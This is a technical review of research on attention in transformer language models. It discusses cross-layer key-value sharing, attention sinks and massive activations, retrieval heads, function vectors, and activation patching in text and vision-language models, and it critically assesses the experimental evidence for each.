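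*A Systematic Study of Cross-Layer KV Sharing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Wu, Wu and Tu, 2024) trained models from scratch with keys and values shared between layers. The models had 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers, and were trained on 100 billion tokens. In the design closest to freezing, the lowest layers compute their own keys and values, and every layer above them reuses the keys and values from the highest of those layers. The averages below cover eight tests, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and SciQ, a set of science questions.

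| Layers with their own keys and values | Average | HellaSwag | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (standard) | 50.2% | 44.6% | 74.8% |
| 11 | 49.6% | 44.2% | 72.1% |
| 7 | 48.9% | 42.8% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 48.0% | 40.2% | 68.4% |

Sharing across the upper half lowers performance only slightly, and the drop grows as the sharing starts lower. The averages understate the drop, because on some tests even the standard model does little better than guessing. Wu and colleagues also found that performance fell significantly when the first layer didn't compute its own keys and values, which is some further evidence that the first attention sublayer is especially important.

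Sun, Dong and colleagues ran a larger test in *You Only Cache Once* (2024), which introduced the YOCO architecture. All the layers in YOCO's upper half share one set of keys and values computed from the output of the lower half. At sizes from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, its loss was comparable to that of a Llama-style transformer trained on the same data. After training on a trillion tokens, a 3-billion-parameter version averaged 63.4% on eight standard tests, compared with 61.9% for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, though the two models' training data differed.

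YOCO also replaces standard attention in the lower half with mechanisms that need less computation, such as attention to a limited window of recent tokens. One of these, gated retention, made YOCO better than the standard transformer, so it may hide some of the harm done by sharing. Because of the replacement, only the upper half can attend directly to every earlier token. When Sun and colleagues hid facts in a text of 128,000 tokens, a long-context version of the 3-billion-parameter model retrieved them with 98% accuracy for one or two facts, 84% for four and 56% for eight. YOCO therefore supports the idea that the context needs little processing after the midpoint, but not the idea that the upper half can do without attention.

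Google has used the same approach in released models. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) reports that the model's top layers reuse the keys and values of a middle layer, which makes prompt processing twice as fast as in Gemma 3 4B. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), 20 of the 35 layers in the E2B model and 18 of the 42 in E4B use sharing. These models score 60.0% and 69.4% on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B scores 67.6%. We can't tell from these scores how much sharing hurts performance, because the models differ in many other ways and neither publication compares a model with an otherwise identical one without sharing.

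Attention in the layers that reuse a cache can be better at identifying important tokens than attention in the layer that wrote it. *Who Should Score the Cache?* (2026) tested this by shrinking the cache, using one layer's attention to choose which tokens to keep. In Gemma 3n, choosing with layer 24 instead of layer 19, which writes the cache, raised scores on 13 long-context tasks by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 23.2).

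## Middle-layer attention to the first token: sinks and massive activations

In many language models, attention weights concentrate sharply in the middle layers, mostly on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers have traced this attention sink to enormous values that an early layer writes into the first token's vector. These values stay in the residual stream through the middle layers and disappear near the final layer.

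### How the first token becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models:

1. An early MLP writes extreme values into a few coordinates of the first token's vector.
2. The values persist in the residual stream, and normalisation turns the vector into almost the same input in every prompt.
3. Many heads in the layers that follow give this input a large share of their attention.
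4. One or a few late sublayers add similar values with the opposite sign, which cancels the originals.

The MLPs in these models can produce such values because they multiply two readings of their input. They compute

m = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where x is the normalised vector, ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates, and SiLU is a nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. In Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes very little for the tokens that develop massive activations. The MLP is then multiplying one linear function of x by another, so its output grows with the square of its input. For each affected coordinate k, this comes to roughly

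m_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

Here s is a direction of length 1 that all the affected coordinates share, and λ_k is a constant of unusually large size. The square makes the MLP very selective. Vectors in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 coordinates, and Norm gives them a length of 64, so (s · x)² is about 1 on average when x points in a random direction and 4,096 when x points exactly along s.

Almost any token gets close to this direction if it comes first. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention sublayer applies a fixed linear map to it, and in the early layers these maps turn its vector towards s. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. The main exceptions are full stops and line breaks. In early heads, these tokens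 attend mostly to themselves, so their situation is much like that of a first token.

In the Qwen models, the values appear within the first fifth of the layers and vanish in the last few, so they are present throughout the middle half:

| Model | Layers | Where the values appear | Where they vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs of layers 4 and 5 | MLP of layer 27, attention of layer 28 |
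| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP of layer 5 | MLPs of layers 45–47, attention of layer 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP of layer 7 | MLPs of layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP of layer 7 | Attention of layer 40 |

Suppose the first token's vector enters normalisation with one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of 1 or −1. Normalisation reduces the 1,000 to about 64 and the other coordinates to about 0.06 or −0.06, whereas it would leave an ordinary vector of only 1s and −1s unchanged. This shrinks almost everything specific to the first token to near zero, so the next sublayer receives nearly the same vector for two first tokens with quite different meanings.

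Each head computes its keys from that copy, so the first token's key hardly varies from prompt to prompt. Whether a head has a sink then depends on its queries. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens match the first token's key better than they match other tokens' keys. Other heads in the same layer read the same massive activation but spread their attention according to the content of the text.

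### How little a sink adds

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) also describes sinks as approximate "no-ops", because the first token's value vectors have near-zero length.

Value-weighted attention takes this into account by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector it applies to, A(i, j) · ‖v(j)‖. Suppose a head divides its attention between the first token and one content token:

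| Invented figures | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Content token | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |

If the content token's weight rises to 0.20 in another prompt and the first token's falls to 0.80, the content token's contribution quadruples to 0.8. The head now moves far more information, but a plot of its weights would show a strong sink in both prompts.

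The output matrix W_O can lengthen or shorten a value vector before it reaches the residual stream, so measuring the length of A(i, j) W_O v(j) is more exact.

### Following the sink through the layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran about 7,500 school maths problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they measured the length of the first token's vector, the sink rate, and an entropy that measures how widely the tokens' vectors are spread. The sink rate is the fraction of heads whose average attention weight on the first token is at least 0.3. The entropy is high if the vectors' total squared length is divided among many directions and close to zero if nearly all of it lies along one.

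The first token's vector length, the entropy and the sink rate change together. The vector becomes thousands of times longer, typically in layers 0–5, and at about the same depth the entropy drops below 0.5 bits and the sink rate rises towards 1. The depth is fixed for each model, and in Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, it is always layer 5. From one layer to the next, changes in the vector's length correlate strongly with changes in entropy (−0.9) and more loosely with changes in the sink rate one layer later (0.58). In the Pythia models tracked during training, the pattern had formed by about step 1,000 of 143,000.

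A sink of this kind therefore begins before the middle half of the model and continues through it, more like a plateau than a peak. If attention weights first rise at half the model's depth, this mechanism doesn't explain the timing.

The paper also proves that one very long vector forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors. The theorem is

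σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where σ₁² is the part of the total squared length, M + R, that lies along the single strongest direction. The number α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first token's. Even if they don't line up at all, the strongest direction has at least M/(M + R) of the total.

In a 100-token prompt where the first vector is 10 times as long as each of the others, M/(M + R) is 100/199, or about 50%. If the first vector is 310 times as long, the ratio Gahtan and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, M/(M + R) is 99.9%, so the entropy must be close to zero.

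Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call this drop compression, but the theorem requires only one long vector. The other 99 could be as varied as they were a layer earlier, so a fall in this entropy is weak evidence that the model has condensed the content of the prompt. In the same paper, they report that simple classifiers trained on the stream do best between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, where the entropy is lowest. They see this as a benefit of compression. The result also shows that a good deal of information about the text survives in those layers.

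To test what causes the sinks, the researchers removed one MLP's output from the first token only, and left the attention output and all other tokens alone:

next h = h + a (without m)

When the researchers removed the first layer's MLP output in Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The sink rate, normally 0.85–1.0, was 0 at every depth. Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build up their massive activations in stages, and removing a single stage only partly reduced the compression. The researchers had to remove the MLP outputs of two layers in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia 410M. They also mention exceptions in which sinks remained after the compression was gone.

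So in Llama 3 8B, the concentration of attention in the middle layers depends on what an MLP does to a single token in the first layer. Plots of this process could be mistaken for evidence that MLPs dominate early processing and attention takes over in the middle. One enormous vector would make the average length of the MLP outputs spike in an early layer. Attention weights would rise soon afterwards and stay high, but neither curve would show how the model processes the rest of the text.

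### Do the middle layers stop mixing tokens?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used these results in an account of the whole model called Mix–Compress–Refine. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, heads spread their attention widely and mix information between tokens. From 20% to 85% of the depth, massive activations are present, most attention goes to the first token, and mixing largely stops. By the last 15%, the other tokens' vectors have grown enough that the first token's vector is less than ten times as long as theirs. Many heads then attend to the current token or the one before it, which lets the model refine its prediction for each token.

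This contradicts the common view that the middle layers integrate context. The main evidence is a "mixing score", the average entropy of the attention weights. A head scores high if it spreads its attention evenly and low if it concentrates on one token. Across models, the score falls from about 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers.

However, a head also gets a low score when it attends only to the token it needs. In "Beats Music is owned by", a head at "by" that attends only to "Music" has the lowest possible entropy, even though it is doing the retrieval that Geva and colleagues describe. According to the paper's appendix, the score can't distinguish a sink from other kinds of sharp attention.

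The sink rate identifies sinks, but it averages a head's attention over all the tokens in a text. In a 100-token prompt, a head could give 95% of its attention to the first token at 99 positions and none at the last, where it fetches the answer. Its average weight on the first token would be about 0.94, so it would count as a sink. The threshold is also low, since a head that gives the first token an average weight of 0.3 still gives 70% of its attention to other tokens.

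Another experiment in the paper suggests that many middle-layer heads are idle by default but can become active on some inputs. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran models on 20,000 passages of educational web text and compared those with the strongest sinks to those with the weakest. Sink strength differed mainly in the middle and last layers. Mixing in the early layers was almost the same for both groups.

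The two views are compatible if most middle-layer heads do little at most tokens, while a few retrieve important information at particular tokens. The attention knockout results of Geva and colleagues support this, because blocking the last word's attention to the subject in these layers would do little harm if tokens had stopped exchanging information. But the sinks are evidence against a version of the common view in which the middle layers matter because tokens exchange more information there overall. By these measures, the broadest exchange happens in the first few layers.

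### Sinks without massive activations

Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks need massive activations by training new models. Their baseline was a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained on 100 billion tokens. They changed one part of the design or training at a time and recorded perplexity, the largest activation, and the share of heads with a sink. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave some token in the first half of the text an average attention weight above 0.3.

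| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Norm replaced by a function that limits each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
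| Gate on each head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The changes to normalisation nearly eliminated massive activations, but about as many heads had sinks as before, or more. In the model that limits each coordinate separately, attention still concentrated on the first token, though the model must have learned another way to mark it. Training the model to predict only tokens far into a text made sinks much rarer but increased the largest activation tenfold.

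The 13% figure may be too low, because Sun and colleagues measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and this training never scored the model's predictions at positions that early. The normalisation results don't have this problem and are enough to show that a model can have sinks without massive activations.

Massive activations can also form without MLPs. A model with all its MLPs replaced by extra attention sublayers still had a largest activation of 637, and 73.9% of its heads had sinks. Its massive activations built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

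The two papers agree that in an ordinary pre-norm model an early MLP writes the massive activation and the heads then use it, but they disagree about whether that activation is the underlying cause of sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that massive activations drive both sinks and compression, which they call two manifestations of a single mechanism. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks and massive activations usually occur together because of the pre-norm design, and that a model can have either without the other.

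Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the experiments. Deleting the massive activation from a trained Llama 3 8B shows that this model's heads have come to depend on it, whereas training a new model without it shows what heads can learn in its absence. The results are compatible, but together they support Sun and colleagues on the general question, because sinks can form without massive activations, which therefore aren't their underlying cause. Neither result contradicts the theorem about entropy, which holds for any model in which one vector is much longer than the rest.

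The gated models also suggest that sinks give the model a way to turn off a head for a particular token. A gate does this directly by multiplying the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. An ordinary head has no gate, and its attention weights must sum to 1, but attending to a token with a very short value vector has almost the same effect. When the model could compute a gate from the current token's vector, sinks almost disappeared and perplexity stayed at 10.1. A fixed gate, which can't respond to the text, left most of the sinks in place.

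Sun and colleagues add that sinks help a head concentrate on nearby tokens, since the first token absorbs attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues emphasise that sinks limit mixing and so stop the tokens' vectors from becoming too alike. The two explanations are largely compatible, and in both, a high weight on the first token means the head reads less from the rest of the text. The gated models show that a language model can predict text just as well without concentrating attention on the first token.

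### Models with only a few full-attention layers

In some newer models, the position of the full-attention layers determines where massive activations peak. Full attention is the standard kind, and it takes a lot of compute on long texts. Linear attention takes less because it keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token, but this makes details harder to recall. Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear use linear attention in most layers and full attention in a few.

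Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, tracked the largest value in the sink token's vector through the layers of such models. They began with ten models that use full attention in one layer out of twelve and cover five types of linear attention at two sizes. Within a stretch of linear layers leading up to a full-attention layer, the value was highest immediately before the full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases.

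The peaks begin to merge as more layers use full attention. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, the value between two peaks averaged 18% of the lower peak when one layer in twelve had full attention, 27% with one in six, and 78% with one in three. An ordinary transformer, where every layer has full attention, has the long plateau that Sun and colleagues describe. The same arrangement of peaks and plateaus appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters.

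Su and colleagues then trained small 24-layer models with a single full-attention layer placed near the start, in the middle or near the end, and the peak moved with that layer. A hybrid model can therefore have a sharp middle-layer spike just because its designers put full attention there.

Su and colleagues traced one peak in a model with full attention in layer 12. Layer 11 writes the large value, the heads in layer 12 use the token as a sink, and an update in layer 12 then cancels most of the value. An ordinary transformer goes through the same cycle over more layers. They suggest that the plateaus form when the cancellation comes later.

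Gates have a weaker effect here than the results of Sun and colleagues might suggest. Adding gates to the outputs of the full-attention layers made the peaks much smaller, but a small peak just before full attention persisted throughout training. Qwen3.5 has such gates and still shows both peaks and plateaus.

In GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, layers that let each token attend to the whole text alternate with layers that let it attend only to a window of recent tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the sink rate in the 20-billion-parameter version jumps up and down from layer to layer, and they suggest this is because the first token is often outside the window in the windowed layers. The heads in these models also have a built-in way to attend to nothing, yet many still use the first token as a sink in the middle layers.

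A model can learn to work without massive activations, but removing them from a trained model can greatly reduce its accuracy. In six hybrid models, Su and colleagues set the four largest coordinates of the first token's vector to zero before each full-attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%, but on one test of finding information hidden in a long text it fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. In the two models where they also zeroed four random coordinates as a comparison, the results stayed close to normal.

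This shows that a head can depend on the sink without getting any useful content from it. One plausible explanation is that without the sink, the head attends more to ordinary tokens and adds information it normally wouldn't. If so, a large drop in performance after removing a massive activation is poor evidence that the first token held information about the text.

### Opposite effects of the two sublayers

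Attention and MLPs also have different effects on how much the tokens' vectors vary. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measures this variation with effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the vectors in a prompt spread. Across 14 models and 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, the effective rank falls to a minimum partway through the model, which the paper calls a bottleneck, and then rises again.

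To separate the effects of the two sublayers, Eliasof measured the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP in Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on three datasets. At the bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%), meaning the tokens' vectors became more varied, and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Both effects had the same direction in all six combinations of model and dataset. The increase from attention is a little surprising, because a head that averages over many tokens ought to make their vectors more alike. The attention sublayer may instead have been adding different information to different tokens.

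The MLP's effect could simply be a result of massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one enormous vector is enough to make a whole set of vectors look compressed. In Qwen2.5 7B, the bottleneck is at about 11% of the model's depth, which corresponds to layer 4 of 28. Sun and colleagues found that the first MLP to write massive activations in this model is in the same layer. The match is approximate because Eliasof located the bottleneck from measurements at only nine depths in that experiment.

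Eliasof also tried a version of the measure that gives every token's vector the same length, and the minimum still fell partway through the model in 91% of cases. This doesn't rule out an effect of vector length, because the calculation subtracts the average vector before rescaling. In a 100-token prompt where the first vector is 310 times as long as each of the others, the first vector shifts the average by about three times the length of an ordinary vector. Subtracting that average leaves the other tokens with a large shared component, so they look alike even after rescaling. Recomputing the effective rank without the first token would be a more direct check.

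Whatever causes the bottleneck, later attention can still read the other tokens. Eliasof took pairs of prompts that differed in one answer option and copied that option's vectors from one prompt into the other at the bottleneck. The copied option became the model's top choice in 9.9% of cases (3.3% to 18.1%), and copying at nearby later layers also changed the model's preferences. Only attention could have carried the difference from the option to the tokens where the model scored its answers, so some heads above the bottleneck must have been reading content from other tokens.

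## Middle-layer attention that fetches information, in text and in images

Researchers have scored attention heads one by one, then removed them or copied their output into other prompts, to find which heads read content and which layers they are in.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy text from the prompt. They hid a short sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. As the model wrote its answer, they checked which token each head gave the largest attention weight. A head "copies" a token if that token is in the needle and is also the one the model writes next. Its retrieval score is

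score = needle tokens the head copies / all needle tokens

so a head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9.

They ran about 600 tests per model on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, using models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families. Only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45–73% scored exactly 0. Further training left the retrieval heads largely in place. A base model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of its long-context or chat versions, but below 0.1 with those of models from other families.

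The score uses only attention weights, so the causal evidence comes from masking heads. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 heads with the highest scores, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Masking random heads did much less damage. In Mistral 7B, masking retrieval heads also made answers to questions about recent news articles less accurate, lowering one measure by up to 23.1%. Masking worsened the answers that the model reached step by step but hardly changed those it gave immediately, presumably because these came mainly from knowledge stored in its weights.

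When a model hallucinated an answer instead of retrieving the needle, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. The same head can therefore attend to the attention sink on one prompt and fetch information on another. The 12 strongest retrieval heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B were active in every context tested, but weaker ones responded only to certain words or contexts. Averaging over ordinary text could easily make these weaker heads look inactive.

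These results show that a few heads do most of the copying, but that doesn't mean those heads are in the middle layers. The score also misses retrieval that isn't literal copying. A head at "by" that reads the vector at "Music" and writes "Apple" would score 0, because "Apple" isn't in the prompt. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) has since used the same score as the starting point for a training method aimed at retrieval heads, but this isn't a new test of which layers those heads are in.

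### Function vectors

Attention can also fetch a description of the task. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a model can infer that it should write an antonym. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for the heads that carry this information:

1. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task.
2. They ran the model on prompts with the example answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task.
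3. In that run, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured the change in the right answer's probability.

Todd and colleagues repeated this for every head and averaged the effects over tasks. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads in 28 layers, the ten heads with the largest effects are mostly in the early-middle layers. At the last token, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. They added up these heads' average outputs for a task and called the sum a function vector.

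They then added the vector to the residual stream on prompts with no examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating English to French, for questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples.

| Model | Layer where they added the vector | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
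| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The choice of heads matters. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream instead of the ten heads' output raised accuracy only to 9.5%. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. With the prompt 'The word "x", means', adding the antonym vector raised the share of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%.

Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that the layers after the addition have to process it. The best layer for adding it therefore depends partly on how much later processing it needs, and may not be the layer where attention normally writes the information.

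This is good evidence that some heads in the first half of the model gather information about the task and that the rest of the model can use it. Inserting the vector is enough to start a task, but the model may not need these particular heads on a normal prompt, since other heads could carry the same information. Todd and colleagues also searched only among attention heads, so their results don't show whether attention matters more than MLPs at this depth.

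*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by finding what came next the last time. The two types are distinct but correlated. Summarizing later work, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that function vectors tend to emerge in the middle layers and remain effective when the wording of the prompt changes.

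### Scoring heads across the whole model

Three papers from 2026 looked at heads in every layer and found something distinctive about the middle ones, but each measured a different property.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, scored heads with an approximation of the Shapley value. In game theory, the Shapley value credits each member of a group with what it adds to every possible subgroup, on average. A layer with 32 heads has over four billion subgroups, so Bouchaffra used only single heads and pairs:

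score(i) = H(i) + ½ Σ I(i, j)

H(i) is the entropy of head i's most-attended positions, which is high if these positions vary a lot between prompts. I(i, j) measures how well they predict the most-attended positions of another head j in the same layer. On 500 GSM8K problems, the highest-scoring heads in TinyLlama are in layers 8–16 of 22.

The formula doesn't use the model's answer, so a high score doesn't mean the answer depends on the head. A head whose attention pattern changes from prompt to prompt can score highly even if it contributes nothing useful.

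The sample size also limits the scores. With 500 examples, the entropy can't exceed the natural logarithm of 500, which is about 6.215. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads has a shared-information value of about 6.215. Bouchaffra interprets this as redundancy between the heads, but the same value would appear if every example produced a different pattern in every head. If many heads in TinyLlama also reach this limit, their scores partly reflect the number of examples.

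Bouchaffra tested the scores by removing heads in only one model, GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38.0. This suggests the scores are somewhat informative. But the test removed roughly the same share of heads from every layer, so it can't show that the middle layers matter most.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for heads that combine information. They recorded the length of every head's output vector at each step as Qwen3-8B-Base solved GSM8K problems, then measured how well the lengths for a pair of heads at one step predict the lengths at the next.

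Some of that information is available from either head alone, and some appears only when we know both. Similarly, if a hallway lamp has a switch at each end, we need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the lamp is on. Zhang and colleagues gave a head a high "composition" score if it kept sharing this joint information with other heads, and a high "preservation" score if it kept sharing information available from either head alone. Heads that lean towards composition are most concentrated in the middle layers, while those that lean towards preservation are more common near the first and last layers.

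The depth of the peak depends on which sublayers the analysis includes. With only the MLPs' contribution, the composition score rises gradually towards the later intermediate layers. Adding attention produces a sharper peak in the intermediate-to-late middle layers. This is some evidence that attention has a role of its own in the middle layers, but the analysis measures only how output lengths vary together, not what the heads read or write.

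The removal test is more informative. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing heads that lean strongly towards composition reduced accuracy the most, followed by removing random heads, then preservation heads. One possible confound is that composition heads cluster in the middle layers, whereas random heads are spread throughout the model. Removing many heads from a few neighbouring layers may do more damage because fewer heads remain there to compensate. Removing random heads from the same layers would have been a better control.

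Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a layer writes information about abstract patterns. They used pairs of sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. A classifier trained on one vocabulary identified patterns in the other most accurately when it read updates from the middle layers. At about the same depth, the identity of the visible word became harder to recover. These updates contain both attention and MLP outputs, so either sublayer could have written the pattern.

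Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, studied how training changes attention to documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, training one version of each model with eight relevant documents per question and another with none. They then gave both versions supporting documents and added up the attention weights from the answer tokens to the documents. For each layer, they reported the head with the highest average total.

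In Qwen3-1.7B, training with documents increased this attention in all four subjects, mainly in the middle layers. The total covers all the document tokens, so a head that finds the relevant sentence can have the same total as one that attends to a punctuation mark. Each layer's value is the maximum over its heads, so a change in one head can raise it. The result describes only the increase from training, so attention to documents could still be highest in other layers.

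In a second experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the training with documents but updated only the attention weights or only the MLP weights. Models with updated attention did better when the documents supported the right answer and were more easily misled when they supported a wrong one. Models with updated MLPs did better without documents and lost less accuracy when the documents were misleading. This is causal evidence that training attention makes a model rely more on its context, but the experiment changed attention in the whole model, so it doesn't show whether the middle layers were responsible.

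### Patching one token or all of them

The roles that attention and MLPs appear to play can also depend on which tokens researchers examine. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 36 layers, numbered from 0.

In one task, the model classified goals as short-term (such as cooking a warm dinner for the family) or long-term (such as becoming a top chef in the city). The researchers copied the output of a single sublayer from the run on one goal into the run on the other and measured how far this moved the model towards the first goal's answer. They used 160 pairs of prompts and patched either the last token or all 34 tokens at once.

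| Tokens patched | Most important attention layers | Most important MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 21, 24, 26, 30 | 27, 28, 31 |
| All 34 tokens | 24, 26, 30, 18 | 18, 8, 10, 27, 9, 11 |

At the last token, attention looks like the main source of the answer, and the MLPs seem only to reinforce it later. The largest attention effect, at layer 24, is about 2.4 times the largest MLP effect, at layer 27. Patching all the tokens also reveals an effect from the MLPs in layers 8–11, although layer 24 still has the largest attention effect.

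These MLPs probably process the description of the goal. A test that patches only the last token can't detect what the MLP in layer 8 adds at "dinner". When the researchers patched the residual stream instead, patching the goal's words in layers 0–19 affected the choice between the answers, while patching the last token in those layers had no detectable effect. Over layers 20–27, the effect of patching the last token rose from under 10% to about 80% of the full difference. This resembles factual recall, where MLPs process the subject's name before attention brings the answer to the last token.

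The table leaves out layer 0, which had very large effects when the researchers patched all the tokens. They attribute these effects to the patch largely swapping the embeddings of the words that differ between the two prompts. An analysis that included layer 0 could overstate how important both sublayers are at the start of the model.

The importance of the MLPs in layers 8–11 may also be specific to this task. In another experiment, the model chose between rewards at different times, such as a smaller sum in six months and a larger one in ten years. The researchers again patched all tokens, using 71 pairs of prompts. The largest attention effects were at layers 24 and 21, but the largest MLP effects were at layers 35 and 31. So patching every token doesn't always make the MLPs in layers 8–11 stand out.

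Rios-Sialer and colleagues warn that the long-term goals often contained words like "top" and "professional". The MLPs in layers 8–11 may be responding to such words rather than to how long a goal will take. Attention at layer 24 is harder to explain this way, because it also mattered in the reward task, where the prompts used explicit amounts and dates. The classification sample excluded 40 pairs the model got wrong, and all the prompts used one template.

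### Attention and MLP outputs in vision-language models

In a typical vision-language model, one network turns an image into a series of vectors, and an adapter converts these into tokens that a language model can process. Image and text tokens then pass through the same layers, but their curves may look quite different.

Shanbhag and colleagues' results for PaliGemma2-10B are the clearest example of an early MLP lead followed by a spike in attention, but the MLP lead is on image tokens and the attention spike, in layers 25–30 of 42, is on text tokens. Attention's share of the update on text tokens is above 90% through most of the model, so the spike doesn't mark the point where attention overtakes the MLP.

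Another result in the paper makes it less likely that this spike matters much for the answer. In tests on 82 images, Shanbhag and colleagues replaced the text tokens' states in layers 38–41 with those from earlier layers. The correct answer's logit fell by 16.70 with states from layers 2–6, but by only 0.21 (from 12.84 to 12.63) with states from layers 18–22, which come before the spike.

By that measure, the text tokens had most of the information they needed before the spike began. A single logit is weak evidence, however, because the model could still have changed its answer if the logits of wrong answers rose after the patch. Removing attention in layers 25–30 and measuring accuracy would be a more direct test.

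The MLP spike at layer 7 of 18 in PaliGemma-3B affects text tokens, while the image tokens barely change. It could be a massive activation on one or a few text tokens. Suppose a prompt has 20 text tokens, and an MLP adds a vector of length 5 to each of 19 tokens and a vector of length 1,900 to the remaining one. That one token raises the average length from 5 to about 100.

The relative measurements give this explanation some support. For text tokens, attention accounts for about 40–60% of the update in most layers. Shanbhag and colleagues compute this share for each token before averaging, so one enormous MLP output would hardly affect the average. If the MLP output had grown at every text token, the MLP's share should have jumped at layer 7 as well. Plotting the tokens individually would show whether the explanation is correct.

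The samples are also small, at 100–200 images from one dataset, and the experiments centre on one question, how many objects are in the image. A larger sample of the same kind would make the averages more precise but wouldn't separate useful attention from sinks.

Sinks on image tokens matter here as well as those on the first text token. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models on 300 images each and found massive activations on image tokens in ten of them. Some of the ten had them on every image, and others on fewer than 2%. In nine of the ten, the image activation appears in a later layer than the text activation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, the text activation appears at block 6 and the image activation at block 16.

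In nine of the ten models, an image token with a massive activation almost always becomes an attention sink. Ngnawé and colleagues counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 30% of the attention that text tokens after the image gave to the image. Attention to an image can therefore become concentrated on one token at a middle layer, often a token in the background.

These image activations also seem to depend on the sink in the text. When the researchers blocked the affected image token from attending to the text sink, the activation disappeared on 75–100% of images in nearly all the models. The activation can also have little influence on the answer. Very small changes to an image could create or remove it, yet the models' yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93–100% of attempts.

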